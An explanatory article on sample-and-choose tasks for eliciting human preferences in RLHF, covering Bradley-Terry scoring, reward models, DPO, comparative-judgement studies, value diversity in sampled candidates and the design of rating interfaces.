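# Sample-and-choose tasks for eliciting human preferences: what pairwise comparisons reveal and what they lose

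## What is a sample-and-choose task, and how does a choice become a training signal?

A sample-and-choose task collects human judgements about the output of an AI system. A language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, generates two or more responses to the same prompt. A person, called the rater, picks the best one. Raters may be paid contractors, experts or ordinary users. Developers pool thousands of these choices into a single score, which they use to train a model or to rank several models.

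The task is best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers use human judgements to learn a way of scoring responses, then train a model to produce responses that score highly. Developers used this method to build ChatGPT and the other early chat assistants. A rater may prefer a response for its accuracy, tone, length or some mixture of these, but the stored record usually includes only which response the rater chose, and every later step relies on that record.

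### From a prompt to a stored choice

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the fullest public accounts of the whole process, describing how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version better at following instructions. The paper's illustrations of what customers typed include the prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career".

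A language model responds to a prompt by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing from that distribution, so two runs on the same prompt normally give different texts. Suppose that response A consists of five short suggestions, and that response B opens with a sentence of sympathy and then gives five longer ones. The rater sees both and clicks on A. The database gains one entry, the preference label, which has three parts: the prompt, the response that won and the response that lost.

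Some interfaces also let the rater declare a tie or say how strong the preference is, but little of that information normally reaches training. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the data to "chosen" and "rejected" before training and keeps any ratings separately.

Reading takes most of a rater's time, which is a reason to show more than two responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues asked about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in this part of the dataset produced far more comparisons than prompts. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them in among all the others, the model trained on them overfitted after a single pass (it fitted the training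 examples too closely to do well on new ones), so the team had to process all the pairs from one ranking together.

### From stored choices to a score

Having people judge every text a model produces during training would be too expensive. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), for example, used two million sampled texts in training. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score, r. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model, with the last layer replaced so that it outputs this single number instead of next-token probabilities.

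The raters never supplied a number, only choices. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a rater chooses one of them:

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Here exp is the exponential function. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it.

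The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the difference in score from raters' choices. Suppose 100 raters see the career prompt with responses A and B, and 75 of them pick A. The odds in A's favour are 3 to 1, and the estimated score difference is the natural logarithm of those odds, ln 3, or about 1.10. If 90 raters picked A, it would be ln 9, or about 2.20. Elo ratings in chess use the same arithmetic in different units. A player who can expect three points from every four games against an opponent is rated about 190 Elo points higher.

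In practice developers seldom have 100 raters for one pair. Ziegler and colleagues sent just 5% of their queries to five raters each, in order to measure agreement. The reward model has to work out the odds by generalising over many different pairs, most of which carry one person's verdict, and it does so by minimising a loss:

loss = - average of ln σ(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response that won, y_l is the response that lost, and σ(z) is shorthand for 1/(1 + exp(-z)), the Bradley-Terry formula again. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the rater picked, averaged over all the stored choices. A confident wrong prediction adds a lot to the loss, while a confident right one adds almost nothing.

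For the 75-to-25 pair, the average loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores A and B equally. It falls to its minimum, 0.56, when A scores 1.10 higher than B. At a difference of 3, which predicts that 95% of raters will pick A, the loss rises to 0.80 because the model is penalized heavily for the 25 people who picked B. Disagreement among raters thus produces a moderate gap between the two scores. Since the loss depends only on differences between scores, the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that responses written by their contractors averaged 0.

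To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted about 72% of the choices of raters whose data they had trained on and about 70% of the choices of the others. Two raters from the main team agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a rater's choices nearly as well as a colleague would. Still, more than a quarter of individual choices went against the models' scores.

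### From a score to a trained model

The last stage uses no raters. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI's teams used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage had no human labels. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* presents a simpler variant, rejection sampling, as a step toward full RLHF. In rejection sampling, developers use the scores to select better training data and train the language model on it.

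Developers do not let the model chase the score without limit. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises the average of

r(x, y) - β ln(new probability of y / old probability of y)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for it. The penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those that the reward model saw in training, since its scores may mean little elsewhere. Ziegler and colleagues had a further reason. Their raters judged only the style of a passage, and the penalty was what kept the text coherent and on topic.

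This trade-off has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best model under the penalty obeys the rule

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

For the career prompt, the result depends heavily on β. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, and their scores differ by ln 3. With β = 1, the trained model writes A three times as often as B, which happens to match the split among the raters. With β = 0.5, it writes A nine times as often. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049 to 1, so the model almost never writes B even though a quarter of the raters preferred it.

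Ziegler and colleagues used similarly small values, setting β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. They had rescaled their scores first, so these values do not carry over directly to the example. But at β = 0.1, the rule would multiply a response's probability by about 22,000 relative to that of a response scoring one standard deviation lower. The rule describes the optimum, and real training runs can stop short of it. In a test where they could estimate the optimum, the team found that training was still significantly short of it after two million samples, though longer training largely closed the gap.

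Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, inverted the rule to calculate the scores from the probabilities. Each score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, plus a term that cancels within each pair. They put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, which lets developers fit the language model directly to the preference labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this makes the method much simpler to implement and more stable.

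The full pipeline worked, as judged by further comparisons. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original with 175 billion. Ziegler and colleagues had already called this kind of test "perilous" when the judges also supplied the training labels, because it shows that the model has fitted their judgements but not whether those judgements capture what the developers care about. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this concern by measuring truthfulness separately and by hiring a separate group of raters, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, although a second group can still share the habits of the first.

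### How comparisons came to be the method

People were building scales from pairwise choices long before language models existed. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which covers qualities that no instrument measures, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. He supposed that each specimen triggers an unspecified process in the observer, and that the results fall along a "psychological continuum". How often observers place one specimen above another then indicates how far apart the two are. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula named after them, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked out in the 1920s for tournament results.

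*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to modern AI. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better one, typically within five seconds. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while training the agent to maximize the reward it predicted. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. They also found that the plain Bradley-Terry formula underestimated human error. People make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is clearly better, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

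Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, having raters choose the best of four passages. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues collected some 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. In 2022, developers used the method to train assistants, including InstructGPT and ChatGPT. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers converse with a model and pick the more helpful of two responses at every turn. For ChatGPT, OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, randomly selected a model-written message, sampled several alternatives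 and had the trainers rank them.

Researchers ask for comparisons partly because good behaviour is hard to capture in a written rule. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that is to scramble an egg. A programmer can write a simple reward that roughly captures the goal, but the robot will often find a way to satisfy it without doing what the programmer wanted. Text is also hard to score by rule. ROUGE, the standard automatic measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries produced by training on their reward model to those produced by training on ROUGE. Comparisons also don't require the rater to be able to do the task. Many people who could not write a good poem, or steer a robot through a backflip, can tell which of two attempts is better.

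The evidence against absolute scores is weaker. Christiano and colleagues say that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, and Ziegler and colleagues report in a footnote that, in early experiments, people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for a number. Both appear to describe working experience rather than controlled tests of raters. Christiano and colleagues did test which signal trains a model better, using a computer in place of the human. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. Comparisons were preferred because they were easier to collect and at least nearly as useful. That is a good engineering reason, but it does not show that a comparison records more of what the rater thinks.

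### Where people still choose

Laboratories still use human comparisons where nobody can write down the right answer. Lambert's examples are which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Laboratories buy these judgements from specialist vendors. Lambert says a typical contract is worth about $500,000, and that much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and vendor are still settling what they want.

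Ordinary users also supply choices, often in passing. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers side by side from different test versions of its models, and image generators commonly offer several pictures to pick from. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) shows visitors the answers of two models and pools their votes into a public leaderboard. According to company figures cited by Lambert, Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within some eight months of starting to sell such comparison tests to businesses.

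Much of the rest now uses checkable rewards. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one or run code against its tests, and training can use the result directly. Developers can also build preference labels without any rater. For the prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase", they sample one response to the full prompt and one to the first sentence alone, use a few lines of code to confirm which response is in lowercase, and store that one as the winner. Lambert notes that in such narrow domains these constructed pairs can work better than pairs that people judged for quality. Human raters are left with questions whose answers can't be checked this way, where two raters can disagree without either being wrong.

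People now share the work on those questions with AI judges. As early as 2023, Rafailov and colleagues cited training data in which a language model made the comparisons and the human contribution was a written rubric, a short text that sets out what to reward. Lambert lists the balance between human and AI feedback among the field's open questions and calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of modern training. Few developers publish their preference data (he names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best exception), so for most current assistants, outsiders cannot tell what share of the choices people made.

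## What can a set of choices establish about the responses shown?

When 75 of 100 raters pick A over B, as in the career example, their choices most firmly establish the order of the two responses: A was more popular among these raters. Even a few raters will usually show this. If each rater has a 75% chance of picking A, a single rater will pick B one time in four, and a majority of five will pick B about one time in ten.

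The size of the split also gives an estimate of distance, though a rougher one. With 100 raters, sampling error leaves a range of roughly 0.65 to 1.55 around the estimated score difference of 1.10. Comparisons measure distance well only between responses close enough for people to disagree about. If all 100 raters pick A, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an infinite gap. A unanimous vote would occur about 37% of the time if A's true choice share were 99%, and about 90% of the time if it were 99.9%, yet the corresponding gaps are 4.6 and 6.9.

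### When comparing beats scoring

Schools faced unreliable scores long before AI developers did. Suppose a strict examiner would give two essays 52 and 58, and a lenient one would give them 66 and 72. Both think the second essay is better by six points. But if the lenient examiner marks the first essay and the strict one marks the second, the essay they both consider worse gets the higher score, 66 to 58. A comparison avoids this because each examiner judges both essays by the same standard, strict or lenient.

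Comparative judgement applies this idea to assessment. Judges look at pairs of students' work and say which is better, and software then fits a score to each piece. In a 2009 trial, 54 judges compared 1,000 pieces of writing by primary school pupils. After 16 judgements of each piece, the scores had a reliability of 0.96, where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from real differences between the pieces. Alastair Pollitt, who helped run the trial, took this as evidence that comparing is far more reliable than marking.

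That figure is probably too high. The software used adaptive pairing, which matches each piece with others whose current scores are similar. A piece that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then paired only with high-scoring pieces, and winning half of those comparisons keeps its score high. This luck spreads the scores out, and the reliability formula treats the extra spread as real differences between the pieces. Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello studied the effect and concluded that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability coefficient.

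A more direct test is to ask the same questions in both forms. Shah, Parekh and colleagues did this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give every item a number or to say which of two items had the higher number. They then converted the first group's numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

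| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
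| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate on every task, even though scores contain more information and can be sorted to produce comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that the two kinds of answer need not contain the same kind of error. People evidently don't compare two cities' distances by estimating each in miles and subtracting.

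The advantage was smaller on the tasks that most resemble choosing between two chatbot responses. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" for these tasks means how often workers contradicted one another. Comparing reduced this error rate by only two percentage points for taglines and five for search results. Some of the remaining disagreement may have come from differences in taste, which a change of format should not remove.

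A comparison may produce fewer errors than a score, but it also holds less information, because it has two possible outcomes and a score out of 100 has many. Shah and colleagues worked out how these two effects balance when researchers pool many answers to estimate the underlying values. With either method, the expected squared error is inversely proportional to the number of answers. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the noise in comparisons is low enough relative to the noise in scores, regardless of how much data researchers collect. Their theorem can't be used to determine how low, because its upper and lower bounds on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000.

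They also tested this on three of their tasks by repeatedly drawing five workers from each group and estimating the true values from their answers. For distances between cities, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores (0.17 against 0.33). For spelling mistakes, where the two groups had been about equally unreliable, scores did marginally better (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was much smaller than the variation between draws. Comparisons still recovered the order better on all three tasks. They recommend trying both methods on a few questions with known answers to see which is less noisy, which is hard to do for questions without known answers, such as which of two poems is better.

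### Good against better, or terrible against bad

However reliable the choices are, some things about the responses cannot be recovered from them. One is whether any of the responses was good. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, since adding the same constant c to both leaves their difference as it was:

(r(A) + c) - (r(B) + c) = r(A) - r(B)

On a scale where zero means barely acceptable, A could be better than B's good response, at 3.10 to 2.00, or A could be bad, at -3.90, and B terrible, at -5.00. The difference is 1.10 in both cases, so the formula predicts that 75% of raters will pick A. Adding raters would not show which description is correct, because both predict the same choices.

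The constant can be different for every prompt, because scores are comparable only between items that a chain of comparisons connects, and raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Shah and colleagues could not use their photograph task in the second analysis partly because the pairs that workers had compared did not link all the photographs together. A reward model scores responses to all prompts on what looks like one scale, but the relative level of scores for different prompts comes from how the network generalises, not from any rater's judgement.

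In principle, this does not affect the training step described earlier. Adding c to every response's score multiplies every factor exp(r/β) by the same amount, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. But the choices give a developer no basis for using the scores as grades, for example to withhold any answer that scores below some threshold or to keep the highest-scoring answers from a large batch of different prompts.

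### Strong preference or little noise

A second quantity that choices leave open is how much the raters cared. Shah and colleagues write the formula with a noise parameter, σ, which the version used for reward models leaves out by setting it to 1:

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(v(A) - v(B))/σ))

Here v is the value that raters place on a response, and σ reflects how erratically they choose. A high σ might mean that they are tired or in a hurry, or that the responses are long and hard to judge. Only the ratio of the value difference to σ affects the choice share, as three cases show:

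- With a value difference of 1.10 and σ = 1, the ratio is 1.10 and 75% pick A.
- With the same difference and σ = 0.5, the ratio is 2.20 and 90% pick A.
- With a difference of 2.20 and σ = 1, the ratio is also 2.20 and 90% pick A.

Someone who sees the share rise from 75% to 90% cannot tell whether raters now value A's advantage twice as much or are choosing with half the noise. Replacing careless raters with careful ones would double the estimated gap in this example without any change in what people value. (A share of 75% can also come from three people in four firmly preferring A and the fourth firmly preferring B, which is a different situation again.)

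If the noise were the same for every pair, dividing by it would only change the units, but some differences are much easier to see than others. Suppose raters place a value of 0.5 on neat formatting, which they notice at a glance (σ = 0.25), and a value of 2 on avoiding a subtle medical error, which they often miss (σ = 4). Then 88% will pick the neater response when a pair differs only in formatting, and 62% will pick the correct one when it differs only in the error. A reward model fitted to these shares would learn a gap of 2.0 for formatting and 0.5 for the error, although the raters care four times as much about the error.

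Researchers need information from outside the choices to separate strength from noise. Shah and colleagues assume in their theorems that σ is known. In their experiments, they rescaled the estimates to fixed endpoints to imitate a researcher who already knows the range of the true values. Nobody knows that range for the value of a chatbot's responses.

### What a single scale assumes

Scoring every response on a single scale also assumes that people's choices fit such a scale. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave a condition under which they do. Under his choice axiom, the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available, a property known as independence from irrelevant alternatives. If the axiom holds, each option can be assigned a positive number so that the probability of choosing it is its number divided by the sum of the numbers for all available options.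 With two options, and exp(r) as the number, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The axiom fails most clearly when options resemble each other. Suppose raters of the career prompt split evenly between the short list, A, and the more sympathetic answer, B. Now add a third response that is almost a copy of A. Under the axiom, each response should get a third of the choices. More plausibly, the raters who prefer short lists split between the two lists, so each list gets 25% and B keeps its 50%. Although no rater's preferences have changed, the odds of A against B have fallen from 1:1 to 1:2, and the estimated gap has grown from zero to 0.69 in B's favour. Language models often produce near-copies when sampled repeatedly, so this distortion can matter whenever raters pick the best of several responses and developers break the result into pairs.

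Showing only two responses at a time doesn't remove the difficulty. In the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 9 to 1. Suppose raters split evenly between A, a list, and B, a sympathetic paragraph, and someone then corrects a typing error in A. As many as 95% of raters might prefer the corrected version of A to the original, because nothing else differs. The formula then predicts that 95% will also prefer it to B, but correcting a typing error would sway few raters who were torn between the list and the paragraph. Raters find it easy to choose between near-identical responses, and applying the formula to those choices overstates the difference in value.

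A weaker requirement is transitivity, which means that if people usually pick A over B and B over C, they should usually pick A over C. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce violations of it with five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each of the others raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The cards showed the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to ignore such a small difference and take the larger prize. But the difference in chance between the first gamble and the last was easy to see, so he expected people to choose the last.

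Eight students chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, and most of them behaved as he had predicted. They tended to prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third and so on, but preferred the last to the first. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. A rater could produce the same kind of cycle with chatbot responses by picking the friendlier of two whenever they seem about equally accurate, and the more accurate one when the difference in accuracy is obvious.

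The result is weaker evidence about people in general than it may seem. Tversky had picked the eight from a group of 18 because they showed signs of intransitivity in a preliminary session. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed his data and those of more than 20 other studies, and argued that many of the results were consistent with people whose preferences are transitive at any one moment but vary over time. For example, someone who ranks three options ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each will pick A over B two-thirds of the time, and will pick B over C and C over A equally often.

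Fitting a single scale gives the same result under either explanation. The best Bradley-Terry fit to that circle gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair. The stored choices follow a regular two-to-one pattern, but the scores are the same as if people had been indifferent between the responses.

### Responses that nobody saw

The choices concern only the responses that raters were shown, which a person or, more often, a model had already selected. A reward model can score any text, but its score for a kind of response that never appeared among the candidates is a guess.

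The gap can exist even when both candidates are of the usual kind. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express. Only features that vary between the two responses are measurable. Suppose a rater's score for a response is a weight w₁ times its clarity plus a weight w₂ times its religious content. The choice depends on the difference:

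w₁ × (difference in clarity) + w₂ × (difference in religious content)

If both responses are equally secular, the second term is zero whatever w₂ is. A devout rater and an atheist will make the same choices, so w₂ can't be estimated from such pairs, however many are collected.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked at how often the sampled responses leave out a kind of reply that some people want. In their example, a person writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only samples secular replies, the data will not show that some people would have preferred a reply that draws on their faith.

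The team first surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses for each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, a model made by Meta, where most of the team worked. The other three varied along a dimension of values, with one at each end and a balanced one between them. Most prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had drawn from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones, and the second from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as autonomy and tolerance.

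People's average choices clustered around the balanced position, but in every country a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values. Almost all the variation was between people within a country rather than between countries.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used an automated GPT-4o judge to place each answer on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models scored toward the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the scales. The team counted only 41% of people's scores as aligned with the models' answers, and even that is generous because it includes everyone who was at least as secular and as self-expressive as the lowest-scoring models. The pattern was similar but looser in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

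Two features of the survey weaken the contrast. First, the main analysis leaves out every case in which a person picked the default Llama answer. An even split among the four options would give 25%, but people picked the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers left these cases out because the default usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave that side two of the four options. Even so, many people liked the kind of answer that the models already give. Second, the exclusion leaves few choices per person. An American who saw 14 prompts on the two main dimensions and picked the default 61% of the time would have five or six choices left, or fewer than three for each dimension, so some of the spread between people must be noise. The survey shows that people will choose different values when offered them,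 but it probably overstates how much individuals differ.

The finding about the models matters more for designing the task, and it doesn't depend on those exclusions. When the team sampled four answers to the same prompt, as a developer would to get a set of candidates, the set contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, averaged across models, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, did not reliably help, and it changed the wording of the answers more than the values they expressed.

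### Asking for different answers

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model to write all four responses together and make them "represent diverse values". The model can see the earlier responses as it writes the later ones, so it can avoid repeating them, which is impossible with independent samples. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. With this instruction, which doesn't mention any particular value such as religion or security, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

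To find out whether this affects what a model can learn, they took prompts from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people had talked with 21 different models, and built three sets of candidates for them. One set came from repeated sampling of Llama, another consisted of PRISM's original responses from the 21 models, and the third came from Llama with the instruction to be diverse. The GPT-4o judge then played a rater who always picks the response closest to one chosen value. The team trained models on these choices and measured how often the judge found the trained model's answers closer to that value than the original model's. A result of 50% means that training achieved nothing. For the smaller of two Llama models, trained with direct preference optimization (the method without a separate reward model), the results were:

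| Value the judge favoured | One model, sampled repeatedly | 21 models | One model, asked for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The judge had a completely one-sided preference and judged every pair, but training on ordinary samples from a single model taught almost nothing about three of the four values. Using 21 models helped slightly with two of them, but much less than asking one model for varied responses. Even secular-rational values, which the models already favour, were easier to learn from diverse candidates, because a secular rater has no basis for choosing among four equally secular responses. Other training methods showed the same general pattern, though some gains were smaller. Simply imitating the winning responses reached only 55% to 57%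 for secular-rational values.

The same judge labelled all three sets, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidates well. But it involves no human choices, and the judge matched the researchers' own labels only 78% to 86% of the time. Zhang and colleagues regard the failure of ordinary sampling as the stronger finding, because if ordinary sampling cannot capture two of the broadest known differences in values, it is unlikely to capture finer ones. Their own method has yet to be shown to work for other kinds of preference.

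They later used it to collect human choices for the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the first message of each conversation, raters chose among three deliberately diverse responses and one default; after that, all four were diverse. The team told raters to go by their own opinion and not by what a company might want. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so disagreement about the same responses is visible, and raters explained 44% of the choices in writing. The raters are less representative than the people in the survey. All of them needed some English, most had higher education, and 69% of those in India were men. The team also provides subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

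Movva and colleagues later compared what Community Alignment and PRISM can measure. They trained a small neural network to find the most consistent differences between paired responses, and used a language model to describe each one. Raters in both projects had received the same instruction to talk about things that mattered to them. In PRISM, the paired responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with a sensitive question. In Community Alignment, they differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget travel, while the style stayed much the same. Community Alignment is therefore better suited to learning what content people prefer, and PRISM to learning how they want a model to handle sensitive questions, such as those about abortion.

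Asking for diverse values can also produce responses that raters dislike for reasons unrelated to those values. In Community Alignment, a response that stressed sustainability and eco-friendly options won 34 percentage points less often than one that did not, after allowing for length. Some raters may have rejected the environmental message, while others may have wanted a holiday recommendation and disliked that one of the four answers lectured them instead. The second explanation is at least plausible because on-topic answers did far better in the same dataset. A developer who treats the figure as a measure of raters' views on environmentalism could therefore be training a model on their objections to irrelevant answers.

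## How does the design of the task change the choice?

Two developers can show raters the same responses and still collect different data, because each decides how many responses to show at once, which answers raters may give, and how much of each answer to keep. The best-known projects made different choices. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. For Llama 2, a family of chat models that Meta released in 2023, raters picked a winner and also said how much better it was. The table compares these designs with those of Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams, InstructGPT and the public Chatbot Arena.

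| Project | Responses shown | Answers the rater could give | What the score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 2 | Left, right, equal, can't compare | The winner, or half a win each for "equal" |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 4 | The best one | The winner against the other three |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 2 | A point on a nine-point scale | The winner |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 4 to 9 | A ranking, with ties allowed | Pairs taken from the ranking |
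| Llama 2, 2023 | 2 | The winner and one of four degrees | The winner and the degree |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 2 | A, B, tie, both bad | The winner, or half a win each for either kind of tie |

### How many responses to show

Showing a rater four responses instead of two makes better use of the time spent reading the prompt and gets more information from each answer. A choice between two responses holds at most one bit of information, the same as a yes-or-no answer. Picking the best of four holds at most two bits, and ranking all four, which has 24 possible outcomes, holds up to 4.6. The best-of-four pick shows that the winner beat the other three but not how those three compare, while a ranking gives the order within all six pairs.

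The extra reading seems to cost less than one might expect. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which they wrote in 2022, compared six interfaces with 360 people. Each person used one interface to steer a program that either summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. In every round the person judged the program's latest results, and an optimiser used those judgements to choose the next ones. Thirty people worked with each combination of task and interface:

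- a slider for a single result
- a choice between two results, with ties allowed
- a slider for each of several results
- a ranking without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a graded ranking, in which people placed results on steps from "terrible" to "excellent"

Ranking several results took longer per round than choosing between two, but no longer per result. People took longer per result with the single slider than with either the two-way choice or the row of sliders, and they went through more rounds before stopping. Having something to compare a result with apparently helped people judge it faster. Ou and colleagues still consider the two-way choice the best option when fast decisions matter most.

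Collecting more answers is less useful if those answers are also less reliable. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) worked with six trained annotators at Google who had spent months picking the best of five summaries. They then gave the same annotators a new interface for ranking as many of the top summaries as they liked. Each version covered 500 articles, with three annotators per article.

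The researchers measured how often two annotators agreed on the best summary, using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46 in the pilot. If all five summaries were equally popular, this would be a drop from agreement on about 67% of articles to 57%. But the pilot changed the screen and the question together, and the annotators were new to both. Kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 judgements, so some of the drop was probably due to unfamiliarity. The result is a reason to check whether ranking makes the top choice less reliable, but it cannot show by how much.

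### Whether to allow ties, "both bad" or "can't tell"

Forced choice gives the developer a usable label every time. It also captures weak preferences, which are informative when combined across many raters. If ties were allowed, a rater who leans slightly toward A might press "equal" to save effort. But forced choice also makes raters who see no difference pick on some basis, and the record does not show who they were.

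Say that 45 of 100 raters prefer A, the short list of career advice, 15 prefer B, the longer and more sympathetic answer, and 40 see nothing between them. The estimated gap depends on what happens to those 40:

| What happens to the 40 | A's choice share | Estimated score difference |
|---|---|---|
| They declare a tie, which counts as half a win each | 65% | 0.62 |
| They declare a tie, which the developer drops | 75% | 1.10 |
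| They must choose, and split evenly | 65% | 0.62 |
| They must choose, and all take the shorter answer, A | 85% | 1.73 |
| They must choose, and all take the longer answer, B | 45% | -0.20 |

In the last row, B wins even though three times as many people had a real preference for A as for B. Length decided the result because people with no real preference used it to choose.

Christiano and colleagues counted an "equal" as half a win for each clip. The loss for such a pair is

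loss = -½ ln σ(d) - ½ ln σ(-d)

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest when d is 0, so every tie pulls the two scores together. They regarded ties as informative for the reward model as long as they were not too common. By contrast, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, dropped all ties before training, on the grounds that a model cannot learn from them with the ordinary loss. Their training labels came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, and about 47% of its comparisons were ties. Dropping ties on that scale can make a modest lead look large, as in the second row of the table.

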